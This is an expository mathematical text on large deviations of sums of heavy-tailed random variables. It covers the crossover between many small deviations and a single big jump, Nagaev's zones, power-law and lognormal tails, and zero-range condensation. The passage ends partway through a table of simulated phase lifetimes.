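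Denisov and colleagues treat excesses proportional to n separately. For summands with finite variance, they require some regularity and a tail that hardly changes over a distance √x. A smooth stretched-exponential tail meets these conditions when α is below 1/2, and then P(S_n > an) ~ n P(X > an) for every fixed a > 0.

The sharp formula can fail for a tail that falls in steps. Suppose the tail probability halves at a single step just below x and is nearly flat for several multiples of σ√n on either side. About half the time, the other summands have a positive total, so the large summand only has to reach a point before the step, which is twice as likely as reaching x. The true probability is therefore about 1.5 n P(X ≥ x). If such steps recur at arbitrarily large x, the ratio of the true probability to n P(X ≥ x) does not converge to 1.

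The threshold n^(1/(2−2α)) is sharp. For integer summands with P(X = k) = C exp(−k^α), Ercolani and colleagues show that, above the crossover, the probability of an excess of exactly x is asymptotic to n P(X = x) if and only if √n σα x^(α−1) tends to zero, which is the insensitivity condition. They prove the corresponding equivalence for weights exp(−(log k)^β) with β above 2, so the boundary in the middle row of the table is also sharp in that range.

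### A case where the correction shows

The contribution of the ordinary summands has a visible effect in branching random walks. In this model, each particle splits into a random number of new ones, on average m > 1, and each new particle moves by an independent random step X. If the population survives, there are about m^n particles after n generations, and each particle's position is a sum S_n of n steps. The rightmost particle should be near the point x where P(S_n > x) is about m^(−n), because about one of the m^n particles is then expected to lie beyond x.

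For a stretched-exponential step, setting the jump cost q x^α equal to n log m gives a first estimate d_n of this point, of order n^(1/α). This estimate lies above the sharp jump threshold only if α is below 2/3. In *The Extremal Point Process for Branching Random Walk with Stretched Exponential Displacements*, Dyszewski and Gantert (2022) therefore needed the tail probability of S_n outside the range where n P(X > x) is accurate. They found the results from the 1960s too implicit and derived a new formula.

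For a centred step with variance 1 and P(X > x) ~ e^(−R(x)), their Theorem 5.1 states that P(S_n > x) ~ n e^(−I(x)) for x in a suitable range around d_n, where

I(x) = the smallest value over s in [0, 1] of R(x − nK′(s)) + n(sK′(s) − K(s)).

Here K(s) is the cumulant expansion of log E[e^(sX)], cut off after a number of terms that depends on α. Tilting the ordinary summands by s makes them supply nK′(s) of the excess and lowers the log-probability by n(sK′(s) − K(s)). The large summand supplies the rest, which lowers the log-probability further by R evaluated at that remainder. With only the quadratic term, K(s) = s²/2, this is the same trade-off as before. For α below 2/3, the difference between I(x) and R(x) tends to zero, and the formula reduces to n P(X > x).

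For α above 2/3, the rightmost particle is typically at d_n + nR′(d_n)/2, to this order. The ordinary steps in its history add up to nR′(d_n), so its one large jump is shorter than d_n by nR′(d_n)/2. For example, with m = 2, R(x) = x^(3/4), unit variance and n = 1,000, the first estimate d_n is about 6,130 and the correction adds about 42. The random fluctuations in the particle's position are only of order 1/R′(d_n), which is about 12 here. When α is below 2/3, the fluctuations are much larger than the correction for large n.

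### Nagaev's five zones

A. V. Nagaev had already derived exact formulas on both sides of the sharp threshold. A year before his integral theorems, he published five local theorems, which give the probability that the sum takes a particular value. For summands with P(X = k) = C exp(−k^α) and mean μ, Ercolani and colleagues recover these five theorems from their own results.

The table uses their notation in simplified form. Let

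g(y) = y^α + (x − y)²/(2nσ²)

be the cost of a jump to y with the rest supplied collectively, and let y be the point near x at which g is smallest. The factor D = (1 − nσ²α(1 − α)y^(α−2))^(−1/2) accounts for random variation in the size of the jump. It tends to 1 once x is much larger than the crossover scale.

| Excess x | P(S_n = μn + x) is asymptotic to | Nagaev's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Below the crossover by at least a fixed fraction | (2πnσ²)^(−1/2) exp(−x²/(2nσ²) + Cramér terms in x) | 1 |
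| At the crossover | The sum of the expressions in the rows above and below | 4 |
| Above the crossover by at least a fixed fraction, but much smaller than n^(1/(2−2α)) | nCD exp(−g(y) + Cramér terms in x − y) | 2 |
| Of order n^(1/(2−2α)) | nC exp(−g(y)) | 5, replaced by 6 |
| Much larger than n^(1/(2−2α)) | nC exp(−x^α) = n P(X = x) | 3 |

In the third row, y minimizes the whole exponent, including the Cramér terms. These terms correct the Gaussian term for the amount x − y that the ordinary summands contribute.

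Nagaev replaced his fifth theorem in a 1970 letter to the editor. The table gives the corrected version, which he numbered 6. It covers excesses x = b n^(1/(2−2α)) with b fixed. The ratio of the probability to n P(X = x) then tends to exp(σ²α²b^(2α−2)/2). This limit is very large for small b and approaches 1 as b grows, matching the last row of the table.

Ercolani and colleagues add that the corrected formula also holds for smaller excesses in the single-jump regime, provided x is much larger than n^(1/(3−3α)). For α = 3/4 this threshold is n^(4/3), so skewness and possibly higher cumulants matter for excesses between n^(4/5) and n^(4/3). For α of 1/2 or less, the threshold is no larger than the crossover scale, so the variance is the only property of the ordinary summands that matters once x is much larger than the crossover scale.

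## Where the two routes cost the same

The cost of many small deviations grows like x², and the cost of one jump grows like x^α. Setting the two equal gives a first estimate of the crossover:

x²/(2nσ²) = q x^α, so x = (2qnσ²)^(1/(2−α)).

This explains the scale n^(1/(2−α)). In the running example with n = 1,000, the estimate is 1,321, and each route costs 36.3 nats there.

The estimate is a little too high because it assumes that the excess comes either entirely from small shifts or entirely from one summand. At x = 1,321, one summand can instead jump by 927 while small shifts in the others supply the remaining 394. This mixture has a leading exponent of 33.7 nats, which makes it about 14 times as likely as either pure route when only leading exponents are compared.

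### Dividing the excess

As before, if one summand supplies y and small shifts supply the rest, the total cost is

g(y) = q y^α + (x − y)²/(2nσ²).

The correction to n P(X ≥ x) came from the minimum of g near y = x. The crossover depends on g over the whole range from y = 0, where small deviations account for all of x, to y = x, where a single jump does.

As y increases from zero, g always rises at first, because the slope of y^α is infinite there. Small shifts alone are therefore always a local minimum. Any other minimum must satisfy the earlier balance condition:

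qαy^(α−1) = (x − y)/(nσ²), or equivalently x = y + nσ²qα y^(α−1).

*Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations* (Smith, 2025) avoids solving for y by using the second form, which gives the excess x for which a jump of size y is best. The cost is then q y^α + nσ²q²α²y^(2α−2)/2. The table applies this to the running example with n = 1,000.

| Jump y | Excess x | Jump share y/x | Cost with this jump | Cost of small shifts alone |
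|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 991 | 0.33 | 27.3 | 20.4 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 27.5 | 20.8 |
| 832 | 1,248 | 0.67 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 900 | 1,300 | 0.69 | 33.3 | 35.2 |
| 1,600 | 1,900 | 0.84 | 41.9 | 75.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,120 | 0.99 | 100.3 | 2,134 |

### Two thresholds

The expression y + nσ²qα y^(α−1) is very large for small y, falls to a minimum and then rises again. Its minimum is the smallest excess for which any jump satisfies the condition. Setting the derivative to zero gives

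y₀ = (α(1−α)qnσ²)^(1/(2−α)) and x₀ = y₀(2−α)/(1−α).

When x is below x₀, g rises steadily from 0 to x, so a jump of any size makes the excess less likely. When x is above x₀, g rises to a peak, falls to a second minimum and rises again. In the running example with n = 1,000, x₀ is 991. The second minimum first appears at a jump of 330, a third of the excess, but g is 27.3 nats there, compared with 20.4 for small shifts alone.

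The crossover is the larger excess x* at which the two minima are equally deep. Equal depth means that q y^α = x²/(2nσ²) − (x − y)²/(2nσ²), and dividing by y gives

q y^(α−1) = (2x − y)/(2nσ²).

The condition for a minimum is qαy^(α−1) = (x − y)/(nσ²). Combining the two equations eliminates q, n and σ², leaving α(2x − y) = 2(x − y). So the jump share at the crossover is

y/x = 2(1−α)/(2−α),

which depends only on α and is exactly twice the share at x₀. Substituting this share back gives

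x* = (2−α) (q nσ² (2−2α)^(−(1−α)))^(1/(2−α)).

For α = 1/2 and q = 1, x* simplifies to 1.5 (nσ²)^(2/3). With 1,000 summands, x* is about 1,248, or 8.1 standard deviations of the sum. A single jump of 832 contributes 28.8 nats to the negative log-probability, and the other summands make up the remaining 416, which adds 3.6 nats.

Allowing mixtures lowers the estimated crossover by 6% in this example and by almost a third when α = 0.9. It also means that, in the running example, a jump becomes the likelier way to reach x = n at about 1,940 summands rather than about 2,300.

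### The rate function

Equating costs does not prove that the sum behaves this way at the crossover. A. V. Nagaev and S. V. Nagaev both covered this range, but Brosset and colleagues describe the earlier rate functions as non-explicit and hard to interpret. Their Theorem 3 treats an excess x = C n^(1/(2−α)) with C fixed, and states that

(n/x²) log P(S_n ≥ x) → −J(C).

Let C* be the value of C at which x equals x*. The rate function J has two parts:

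- For C up to C*, J(C) = 1/(2σ²), the same constant as in the collective regime.
- For C above C*, J(C) = q(1−t)^α/C^(2−α) + t²/(2σ²), where t is the smaller solution of t(1−t)^(1−α) = αqσ²/C^(2−α).

Here t is the share of the excess that the ordinary summands contribute. For large C, t falls in proportion to C^(−(2−α)), and the cost approaches that of a single jump of size x.

The proof uses the same cut at x^(1−α) as the argument for small deviations. It treats one summand above the cut and the sum of the n − 1 summands below it as two independent quantities. The exponents of their tail probabilities are known, and the contraction principle gives the exponent for their total by minimizing the sum of the two exponents over all ways to divide x between them. Further summands may also exceed the cut, but each adds only a term of order x^(α(1−α)) to the exponent, which is negligible compared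 with x^α. So the terms with several summands above the cut have the same leading exponent as the term with one.

When α = 1/2, the condition for the best jump is a cubic equation in √y, which has a closed solution:

√y = 2√(x/3) cos(θ/3), where cos θ = −(q nσ²/4)(3/x)^(3/2).

The solution exists only if the right-hand side of the second equation is at least −1, which is equivalent to x ≥ x₀. At x*, θ is 135 degrees, so θ/3 is 45 degrees and y is two thirds of x.

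### A sudden change

In the example, the best jump size changes abruptly from 0 to 832 as x passes 1,248. The other summands then supply 416 instead of 1,248, so their average shift falls from 1.25 to 0.42.

Jumps of intermediate size are less likely than either alternative. At x*, g has a local maximum of 37.5 nats at a jump of about 111. This is 5 nats above either minimum, so the mixture is about 150 times less likely. The difference grows like n^(α/(2−α)) and is 50 nats with a million summands.

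The total cost is continuous at x*, but its slope drops there. Just below x*, the slope is x/(nσ²), or 0.052 nats per unit of excess. Just above x*, it is (x − y)/(nσ²), or 0.017 nats per unit. In general, the slope falls to α/(2−α) times its previous value. Smith notes that physicists often interpret this corner as a condensation transition, from a homogeneous phase in which all summands are of similar size to a condensed phase in which one summand is of the order of the whole excess.

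With finitely many summands, both routes have positive probability on either side of x*. Near x*, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of e each time x increases by nσ²/y. This increase is 29 in the example, or 2.3% of x*. With a million summands it is 288, or 0.23% of x*, so the change becomes sharper relative to x* as n grows.

A second large jump never helps. Once one summand contributes y, the others need to add up to only x − y. This remainder is largest when x = x₀, where it is 660 in the example, and it shrinks as x grows. Because it is always below x₀, g for the remaining summands has no minimum with a jump.

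### Dependence on α

The table gives the exponent of n in the crossover scale, the jump share at x* and 2x*, and the exponent of n in the sharp jump threshold.

| α | Crossover exponent | Jump share at x* | Jump share at 2x* | Sharp-threshold exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 5 |

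For small α, the jump supplies nearly all of the excess as soon as it becomes the likelier route. For α = 0.9, it supplies less than a fifth at the crossover, and the ordinary summands supply the rest. The jump's share rises to two thirds when the excess is twice its crossover value.

At a fixed multiple of x*, the jump share doesn't depend on n. The jump share approaches 1 as x becomes much larger than x*, even if x is far below the sharp jump threshold.

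### How accurate is the crossover formula?

The formula for x* uses only the leading term of each route's negative log-probability. The next table lists the main corrections at x* in the running example. A negative number means the route is more likely than we would estimate from its leading term alone.

| Nats | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading cost of either route | 32.5 | 324.5 |
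| Small shifts: factor in front of the exponential | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Small shifts: first Cramér correction | −11.8 | −1.2 |
| Small shifts: next two Cramér corrections | +4.3 and −8.8 | +0.004 and −0.0001 |
| Jump: choice among n summands, and its sign | −6.2 | −13.1 |

The last row combines log n, which is 6.9 for a thousand summands, with a loss of 0.7 because only half of the large values are positive.

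With 1,000 summands, the Cramér corrections are too large to be useful. The first reduces the leading term by more than a third, and the third correction is twice the size of the second. Near x*, the negative log-probabilities of the two routes differ in slope by 0.035 nats per unit of excess, so an error of 10 nats in either one moves the crossover by nearly 300 units. The formula therefore locates the crossover only roughly.

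With a million summands, the Cramér corrections are small, and the largest correction comes from the number of summands that could make the jump. All the corrections in the table together lower the balance point by 4%, from 124,805 to about 120,000.

Skewed summands have larger corrections. In the model of insurance claims, which takes the absolute value of the running example minus its mean, x* is 1,105 when n = 1,000. The leading term of the negative log-probability is then 30.5 nats, but the skewness correction for the collective route is 16.6 nats. When α = 1/2, this correction does not shrink as n grows, because it is proportional to x³/n² and x* is proportional to n^(2/3). It becomes less important only because the leading term grows, reaching 305 nats for a million summands.

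Smith finds that, for the one-sided density proportional to exp(−x^α), the ratio of the true probability to the leading-order formula grows like a power of n when α is below 1/2 and like a stretched exponential of n when α is above 1/2. For the symmetric density, the boundary is 2/3. These are also the values above which the cubic and quartic Cramér terms, respectively, matter within the collective regime.

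Even above these boundaries, the leading formula gives the right logarithm in the limit, because the leading term grows faster than the corrections. But convergence can be very slow. For symmetric summands with α = 0.9, the ratio of the quartic correction to the leading term falls like n^(−2/11), so reducing it tenfold takes about 300,000 times as many summands.

Small values of α have the opposite problem. The leading term of the negative log-probability at the crossover grows like n^(α/(2−α)), which is only n^(1/7) for α = 1/4. For the symmetric variable with P(|X| ≥ x) = exp(−x^(1/4)) and a million summands, this term is 35 nats, while log n is 13.8. The log n correction for the number of summands is therefore large, even though the Cramér terms are asymptotically unimportant.

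### Numerical tests

Smith compared the leading formula with exact probability densities, which he computed by numerically convolving the density of one summand with itself. One of his cases has 201 summands with the symmetric density ¼ exp(−√|x|). It has α = 1/2 and q = 1 like the running example, but each summand has a variance of 120. The variance of the sum is 24,120, almost the same as for 1,000 summands in the running example, so the formula gives nearly the same crossover, about 1,252.

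Smith reports that near this crossover, the leading formula underestimates the density by several orders of magnitude, even for n as large as 10,000. He says that a good description may require 100,000 summands or more. About 30 are usually enough for the central limit theorem to describe typical fluctuations. This error matters in practice because the events can have probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ or higher, which he considers large enough to observe in some systems. His corrections treat the ranges below, near and above the crossover separately.

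A single formula for all three comes from Burov (2026), in *A Gaussian-Remainder Hierarchy for Sums of Random Variables with Big-Jump Statistics*. He writes the density p of one summand as a Gaussian density with the same mean and variance, plus a remainder. The density of the sum then becomes a sum of terms with 0, 1, 2, … remainders. Keeping only the terms with at most one remainder gives

density of S_n at x ≈ n (p ∗ G_(n−1))(x) − (n−1) G_n(x),

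where G_k is the Gaussian density with variance kσ², and ∗ denotes convolution. The first term treats one summand exactly and the other n − 1 as Gaussian. The subtraction is necessary because the first term counts the Gaussian centre n times. Each convolution with p also averages over every possible size of the large summand, so the formula includes the mixtures described above.

Burov tested this on the same density as Smith. With 50 summands, the approximation followed the exact density through the centre, crossover and tail on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of the two showed less satisfactory agreement, with the largest errors near the crossover, where it had a pronounced dip for 500 summands. Including the terms with two remainders reduced the error but left a visible difference, which Burov attributes to configurations in which more than one summand is unusually large. This is compatible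 with a limit that has only one jump, because at finite n several moderately large summands can contribute to what the leading formula counts as a collective deviation.

*Beyond the Big Jump* (2026) works from the other side, with an expansion for large x that starts from a single jump. For the density in his tests, Burov includes a formula of this type by Bassanoni and Hamdi:

density of S_n at x ≈ n p(x) (1 + 15/x)^(n−1).

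The number 15 is σ²q²α²/2, so for large x the extra factor is close to exp(nσ²q²α²x^(2α−2)/2), the correction found earlier. In Burov's comparison, the formula was more accurate than n p(x) in the tail, but it does not apply to the crossover or the centre.

### Power laws

For power-law tails, the crossover comes much sooner. Suppose that P(X ≥ x) falls like x^(−p) with p above 2, so that the variance is finite. A theorem of S. V. Nagaev, as stated by Nakahara (2011), in *Uniform Estimates for Distributions of the Sum of i.i.d. Random Variables*, says that

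P(S_n ≥ x) ≈ P(Z ≥ x/(σ√n)) + n P(X ≥ x),

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The ratio of the two sides tends to 1 uniformly for all x above σ√n, provided that the lower tail is not too heavy. The probabilities of the two routes simply add.

To find the crossover, note that x is only slightly larger than √n, so n P(X ≥ x) is roughly n · n^(−p/2). Its negative logarithm is (p/2 − 1) log n. Setting this equal to x²/(2nσ²) gives

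x ≈ √((p−2) nσ² log n).

Without the factor n for the choice of summand, the result would contain p instead of p − 2. This factor affects the leading term for a power law because the negative log-probability is a multiple of log n. For a stretched exponential, the negative log-probability grows like a power of n, so log n is only a correction.

The power-law variable in the first table of tails has p = 3 and the same variance as the running example. By the formula, its crossover is at 2.6 standard deviations of the sum for n = 1,000 and 3.7 for n = 1,000,000. Equating the two terms of Nagaev's formula directly gives 3.3 and 4.4. For the stretched-exponential example, the crossover is at 8.1 and 25.5 standard deviations. Many small deviations therefore explain a far wider range of excesses there than for the power-law variable.

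Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2024), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, describe the changeover exactly. For a tail L(x)x^(−p), where L varies slowly, let

γ = x²/(2nσ²) − (p/2 − 1) log n − ½(p − 1) log log n + log L(√(n log n)).

If γ tends to a finite limit as n grows, then

P(S_n ≥ x)/(n P(X ≥ x)) → 1 + c e^(−γ), with c = σ^p (p−2)^((p−1)/2)/√(2π).

The term 1 comes from one large jump, and the term c e^(−γ) comes from many small deviations. The odds of one route against the other change by a factor of e when x²/(2nσ²) changes by 1. For large n, this requires x to change by much less than one standard deviation of the sum. If γ tends to infinity, the approximation n P(X ≥ x) becomes asymptotically exact.

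No equally simple sum describes stretched-exponential tails, because n P(X ≥ x) already underestimates the probability of the jump route at the crossover x*. In the running example, it is too small by a factor of about 20 for 1,000 summands and by a factor of more than a trillion for a million.

The power-law crossover also occurs in branching random walks. *Large deviations for the branching random walk with heavy-tailed associated random walk* (Stonner, 2026) studies a weighted count of the particles that are unusually far out after n generations. Under the paper's assumptions, one large step in each such particle's history determines this count once the excess distance is at least aσ√(n log n), where a is any constant greater than √(p−2).

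As p approaches 2, the constant p − 2 goes to zero, so the crossover needs a more careful estimate. Let r be n P(X > σ√n), the expected number of summands larger than one standard deviation of the sum. Berger and colleagues put the crossover at about √(2 log(1/r)) standard deviations, which agrees with the previous formula for p above 2 and still applies at p = 2 under suitable conditions. Nakahara shows that Nagaev's sum may fail at p = 2 even if the variance is finite, but is accurate if the Gaussian term uses only the part of the variance from summands below √n. For p below 2 the variance is infinite, and every large deviation comes from one jump.

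### Lognormal-like tails

Tails of the form exp(−(log x)^β) with β above 2 are lighter than every power law and heavier than every stretched exponential. Equating the two costs gives x²/(2nσ²) = (log x)^β. Since x is again √n times a power of log n, log x is close to ½ log n for large n, and the crossover is near

√(2nσ² (½ log n)^β).

Ercolani and colleagues state the crossover as √(2nσ²(log n)^β). This has the same order but a different constant because of the factor ½. They suspect their restriction to β above 2 is technical.

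The ordinary summands contribute less at this crossover than they do for stretched exponentials. The table gives the leading behaviour for large n.

| Tail | Crossover, in standard deviations of the sum | Share supplied by the other summands there |
|---|---|---|
| Power law x^(−p), p > 2 | √((p−2) log n) | p/((p−2) log n) |
| exp(−(log x)^β), β > 2 | √(2(½ log n)^β) | β/log n |
| exp(−q x^α), 0 < α < 1 | of order n^(α/(4−2α)) | α/(2−α) |

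For the stretched exponential, the jump's share of the excess at the point where it becomes the likelier route stays fixed as n grows. For the other two tails, that share approaches the whole excess, but only at very large n. For β = 3 and n = 10¹², the other summands still supply roughly a tenth.

### The limits of α

As α approaches 0, x* approaches √(2qnσ²), which is √(2q) standard deviations of the sum. The collective regime shrinks to the range covered by the central limit theorem, and the jump share at the crossover tends to 1. This resembles the power-law case, except that the limit lacks the factor √(log n). That factor arises because any of the n summands can be the large one, an effect that the leading formula for x* omits. For small α, it remains important unless n is enormous.

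As α approaches 1, the two thresholds x₀ and x* merge at qnσ², which is proportional to n, and the jump share at the crossover tends to 0, so the sudden change becomes gradual. If α were exactly 1 in g, each unit of a jump would lower the log-probability by q, while each extra unit from small shifts would lower it by x/(nσ²). Small shifts would therefore supply the whole deviation until x/(nσ²) reached q, and one summand would supply everything beyond that point.

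But the Gaussian cost is inaccurate for excesses proportional to n, so this limit does not describe exponential tails correctly. For a two-sided exponential with P(|X| ≥ x) = exp(−qx), the variance is 2/q² and the predicted change is at an average excess of 2/q per summand. The exact cost from Cramér's theorem rises there by only 0.62q per unit of excess, and its slope stays below q, the cost per unit of a single large jump, for every excess. Adding to the excess through many small shifts therefore always costs less, and no single summand dominates.

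## What the summands look like when the sum is large

We can also use the probabilities of the two routes to describe the individual summands when the sum is large. The theorems below condition on the sum exceeding its mean by exactly x. Conditioning on S_n ≥ x gives nearly the same results, because the sum then rarely exceeds x by much. In the running example with n = 1,000 and x just above the crossover x*, each further unit of excess lowers the log-probability by 0.017 nats, so the sum typically overshoots 1,248 by about 60.

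### The largest summand

*Zero-range condensation at criticality* (Armendáriz, Grosskinsky and Loulakis, 2009) treats sums of non-negative integers with P(X = k) close to a constant times exp(−q k^α). It finds the limiting distribution of the largest summand on both sides of the crossover.

Below the crossover, this distribution is the same as it would be without any condition on the sum. The largest of n independent summands lies near the level y that one of them exceeds on average. Setting n exp(−q y^α) equal to 1 gives, to leading order,

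y ≈ ((log n)/q)^(1/α).

So the largest summand grows only like a power of log n, even though the excess may be of order n^(1/(2−α)). The largest summand's fluctuations follow the Gumbel distribution, a standard limit law for maxima, and have size about y^(1−α)/(qα), the distance over which the tail falls by a factor of e.

Above the crossover, the largest summand divided by x tends to the jump share a, which the balance condition for the best jump determines. The fluctuations around this value are Gaussian and of order √n, with variance

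nσ²/(1 − (1−α)(1−a)/a).

When the jump accounts for almost all of the sum, a is close to 1 and the variance of the jump's size is nσ², because the sum is fixed and the jump has to offset the fluctuations of the other summands exactly. For smaller a the variance is larger, because g is flatter around its minimum. At the crossover with α = 1/2, a is 2/3 and the variance is a third larger than nσ².

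In the running example, only half of the large values are positive, so n/2 replaces n in the formula. With a million summands and no condition on the sum, the largest summand is near 170. Just below the crossover, the tilt still raises it to about 200 because convergence is slow. Just above the crossover, the largest summand is near 83,200, with a standard deviation of about 5,700.

In a window close to x*, both kinds of outcome have substantial probability. The largest summand's share of the excess then converges to a random limit, which is either 0 or 2(1−α)/(2−α). Armendáriz and colleagues locate this window explicitly for α below 1/2. Its width is of order nσ²/y, where y is now the size of the jump at the crossover, and its centre lies about (3/2) log n such widths below x*. Of this (3/2) log n, log n comes from the choice of the summand that jumps, and (1/2) log n comes from the factor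 1/√n in the Gaussian probability of hitting an exact value. For α of 1/2 or more, the Cramér corrections also move the window, and there is no equally simple formula for its location.

One simulation used α = 0.4, q = 5 and 1,024 summands. For these values, the leading formula gives x* = 559, and the logarithmic correction lowers this to 494. The excess was set at 498. Of the four outcomes plotted, some had no large summand, and in the others a single summand held about three quarters of the excess, as the theory predicts for this α.

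The window is much narrower than the jump, so most of what the largest summand gains at the crossover comes from the other summands.

### The other summands

Below the crossover, the excess is spread evenly over the summands. Armendáriz and colleagues prove this by adding up the deviations of the first k summands from the average of all n, for k = 1 to n. After division by σ√n, the resulting path converges to a Brownian bridge, which is Brownian motion conditioned to end at zero. A block of summands with a disproportionate share of the excess would appear as a steep rise in the path.

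Above the crossover, the same holds for the summands other than the largest, except that the path also has a random slope. The slope arises because these other summands, none of which is large, compensate for the fluctuation of the largest.

Far above the sharp jump threshold, the n − 1 smaller summands contribute much less to the excess than their usual fluctuation of σ√n. By an earlier theorem of Armendáriz and Loulakis, they then behave like independent draws from the original distribution.

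### The cost of any set of large summands

These limit theorems describe typical outcomes. *Large deviations for the maximum and reversed order statistics of Weibull-like variables* (Jansen, 2024) also gives the probabilities of atypical ones. In that paper, the summands are non-negative integers with P(X = k) = c exp(−k^α), so q = 1, and the excess is s n^(1/(2−α)) with s fixed.

Sort the summands in decreasing order and divide them by n^(1/(2−α)). This produces a sequence x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ …, in which an ordinary summand is close to zero. To each such sequence Jansen assigns the cost

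F_s(x₁, x₂, …) = Σ x_j^α + (s − Σ x_j)²/(2σ²).

The first sum is the cost of the individual jumps. The second term is the cost of supplying the rest of the excess through small shifts. Given the sum, the probability that the sorted summands are close to a particular sequence is, to leading order in the exponent,

exp(−n^(α/(2−α)) [F_s(x₁, x₂, …) − min F_s]).

The proof fixes the ℓ largest summands and applies the tilting argument to the rest, which must all lie below κn^(1/(2−α)). This cut is much higher than the level x^(1−α) in the earlier truncation argument, but tilting still works if κ is small enough, because the tilt then offsets only part of the decay of exp(−k^α) below the cut. The probability that at least ℓ summands exceed the cut is at most roughly exp(−ℓκ^α n^(α/(2−α))), which is negligible if ℓ is large enough.

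The cost of a given largest summand y follows by minimizing F_s over all the smaller ones. Call the result f_s(y). It satisfies the recursive equation

f_s(y) = y^α + the smallest value of f_(s−y)(z) for z between 0 and y.

The largest summand, y, contributes y^α and leaves an excess of s − y. The same problem then applies to this smaller excess, except that the next largest summand can't exceed y. Equations of this form are standard in dynamic programming, where they split a sequence of decisions into the first decision and the remaining problem.

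### When two jumps are cheaper than one

As before, the optimal sequence has at most one jump, because merging several jumps into one lowers Σ x_j^α and leaves the quadratic term unchanged.

Merging also raises the maximum, however, so it is not available when the largest summand has to equal y. If y is small compared with s, a single jump leaves a large remainder for small shifts to supply, and a second jump may lower the total. The natural guess for f_s(y) is the one-jump cost

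g_s(y) = y^α + (s − y)²/(2σ²).

Jansen proves that this guess is right for every y as long as s is at most a second threshold s₂, which is strictly larger than the crossover value s₁. When s exceeds s₂, f_s(y) is smaller than g_s(y) for a middle range of y.

Her criterion leads to a simple formula for s₂. The first case in which a second jump pays has two equal jumps of size y. Adding the second changes the cost by y^α − (s−y)y/σ² + y²/(2σ²), which is negative when

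s > σ²y^(α−1) + 3y/2.

The smallest value of the right-hand side is s₂. The crossover s₁ is the smallest value of the same expression with y/2 in place of 3y/2, so

s₂/s₁ = 3^((1−α)/(2−α)).

For α = 1/2 and σ² = 1, s₁ is 1.5 and s₂ is about 2.16. At s₂, the two jumps have size 0.48. The ratio s₂/s₁ is 1.60 for α = 1/4 and 1.10 for α = 0.9.

The table is for s = 3, twice the crossover value, with α = 1/2 and σ² = 1. Sizes are in units of n^(2/3), and negative log-probabilities are in units of n^(1/3) nats.

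| Largest summand | Cost with one jump | Lowest cost | Jumps in the cheapest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4.28 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.83 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 1 |
| 2.70 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1 |

With 1,000 summands, s = 3 corresponds to an excess of 300. If the largest summand is 100, a second summand of 100 is about 150 times as likely as no second jump, based on the leading exponents. But the largest summand is rarely 100; it is typically about 270.

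### The barrier

At the crossover, s is below s₂, so the one-jump cost is exact to leading order. For α = 1/2 and σ² = 1 it is

g(y) = √y + (1.5 − y)²/2.

- At y = 0, the small shifts supply everything, and the cost is 1.5²/2 = 1.125.
- At y = 1, the jump costs 1 and the remaining 0.5 costs 0.125, which again makes 1.125.
- Between them, g has a maximum at y = 0.134, where the cost is 0.366 + 0.933 = 1.299.

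The two likely states are therefore separated by a barrier of 0.174 n^(1/3) nats when σ² = 1. This is 1.7 nats for a thousand summands, 17 for a million and 174 for a billion. The height is also proportional to the cube root of σ². In the running example σ² = 24, so the barrier is 2.9 times as high, which gives the 5 nats found earlier for n = 1,000.

The barrier is much closer to the state without a jump than to the state with one. With a million summands of variance 1, the excess at the crossover is 15,000 and the jump is 10,000, but the probability between the two states is lowest when the largest summand is only 1,340. Below that size, increasing the largest summand lowers its own probability by a larger factor than it raises the probability that the other summands make up the rest of the excess.

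As s increases, the barrier on the side of the even state shrinks but does not vanish. It is 0.084 at s = 3 and about 1/(4s) for larger s. In terms of the excess x, this is n/(4x) nats, so it falls below one nat when x is comparable to n. The barrier on the other side grows and is 2.9 at s = 3. Second jumps do not affect either height, because at the peak the largest summand is too small for another of the same size to help.

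### Particles hopping between sites

The barrier matters most in systems that change over time. Physicists study this with the zero-range process, in which particles hop between n sites. A site with k particles releases one at a rate g(k) that depends only on k, and the particle moves to another site according to fixed probabilities. If g(k) decreases with k, crowded sites lose particles more slowly than sparse ones, so the particles effectively attract each other.

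For rates of the form

g(k) = 1 + b/k^(1−α),

the equilibrium distribution is a conditional law of independent summands. Each site has a weight w(k) with w(k−1)/w(k) = g(k), and multiplying these ratios gives a weight that decays like exp(−(b/α)k^α). Hopping preserves the total number of particles, so in equilibrium the site counts are independent stretched-exponential variables conditioned on their sum. Jansen chooses slightly different rates that make the weight exactly exp(−k^α).

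The theorems about sums thus apply to particles. Up to the crossover, surplus particles spread over all the sites, a state physicists call the fluid phase. Above it, one site holds most or all of the surplus, forming a condensate. These equilibrium results do not depend on how the sites are connected, provided the hopping probabilities favour no site over another.

Chleboun and Grosskinsky (2010), in *Finite size effects and metastability in zero-range condensation*, explain the balance condition in terms of particle flow. A site with y particles releases them at rate 1 + b/y^(1−α). The remaining surplus of x − y is spread over the rest of the system, which sends particles back at a rate of about 1 + (x−y)/(nσ²). Since b = qα, equating the two rates gives the condition for a stationary point of the cost. A cluster smaller than the barrier size loses particles faster than it gains them and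 dissolves, while a larger one grows until the flows balance again at the second minimum.

They prove the formula for the rate function only where the remaining sites are unlikely to form another cluster, and they suggest that it may fail elsewhere because another cluster could form. For α = 1/2 and σ² = q = 1, their condition covers every size of the largest site up to s = 1.89. Jansen's result extends the description to all s.

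### How long each state lasts

Chleboun and Grosskinsky simulated 695 particles on 1,000 sites with α = 1/2 and b = 4, which is close to the crossover. The system switched back and forth between the two phases, and the waiting times in the fluid phase were very nearly exponentially distributed. A condensate stayed at the same site until it dissolved, and the next one formed at a random site.

With b = 4, a site with k particles releases them at a rate of 1 + 4/√k per unit of time. The average lifetimes were estimated by treating the number of particles at the fullest site as a random walk with the correct equilibrium distribution. The table compares the estimate with simulations for three ways of connecting the sites.

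| | Fluid phase | Condensed phase |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk estimate | 161,000 | 151,000 |
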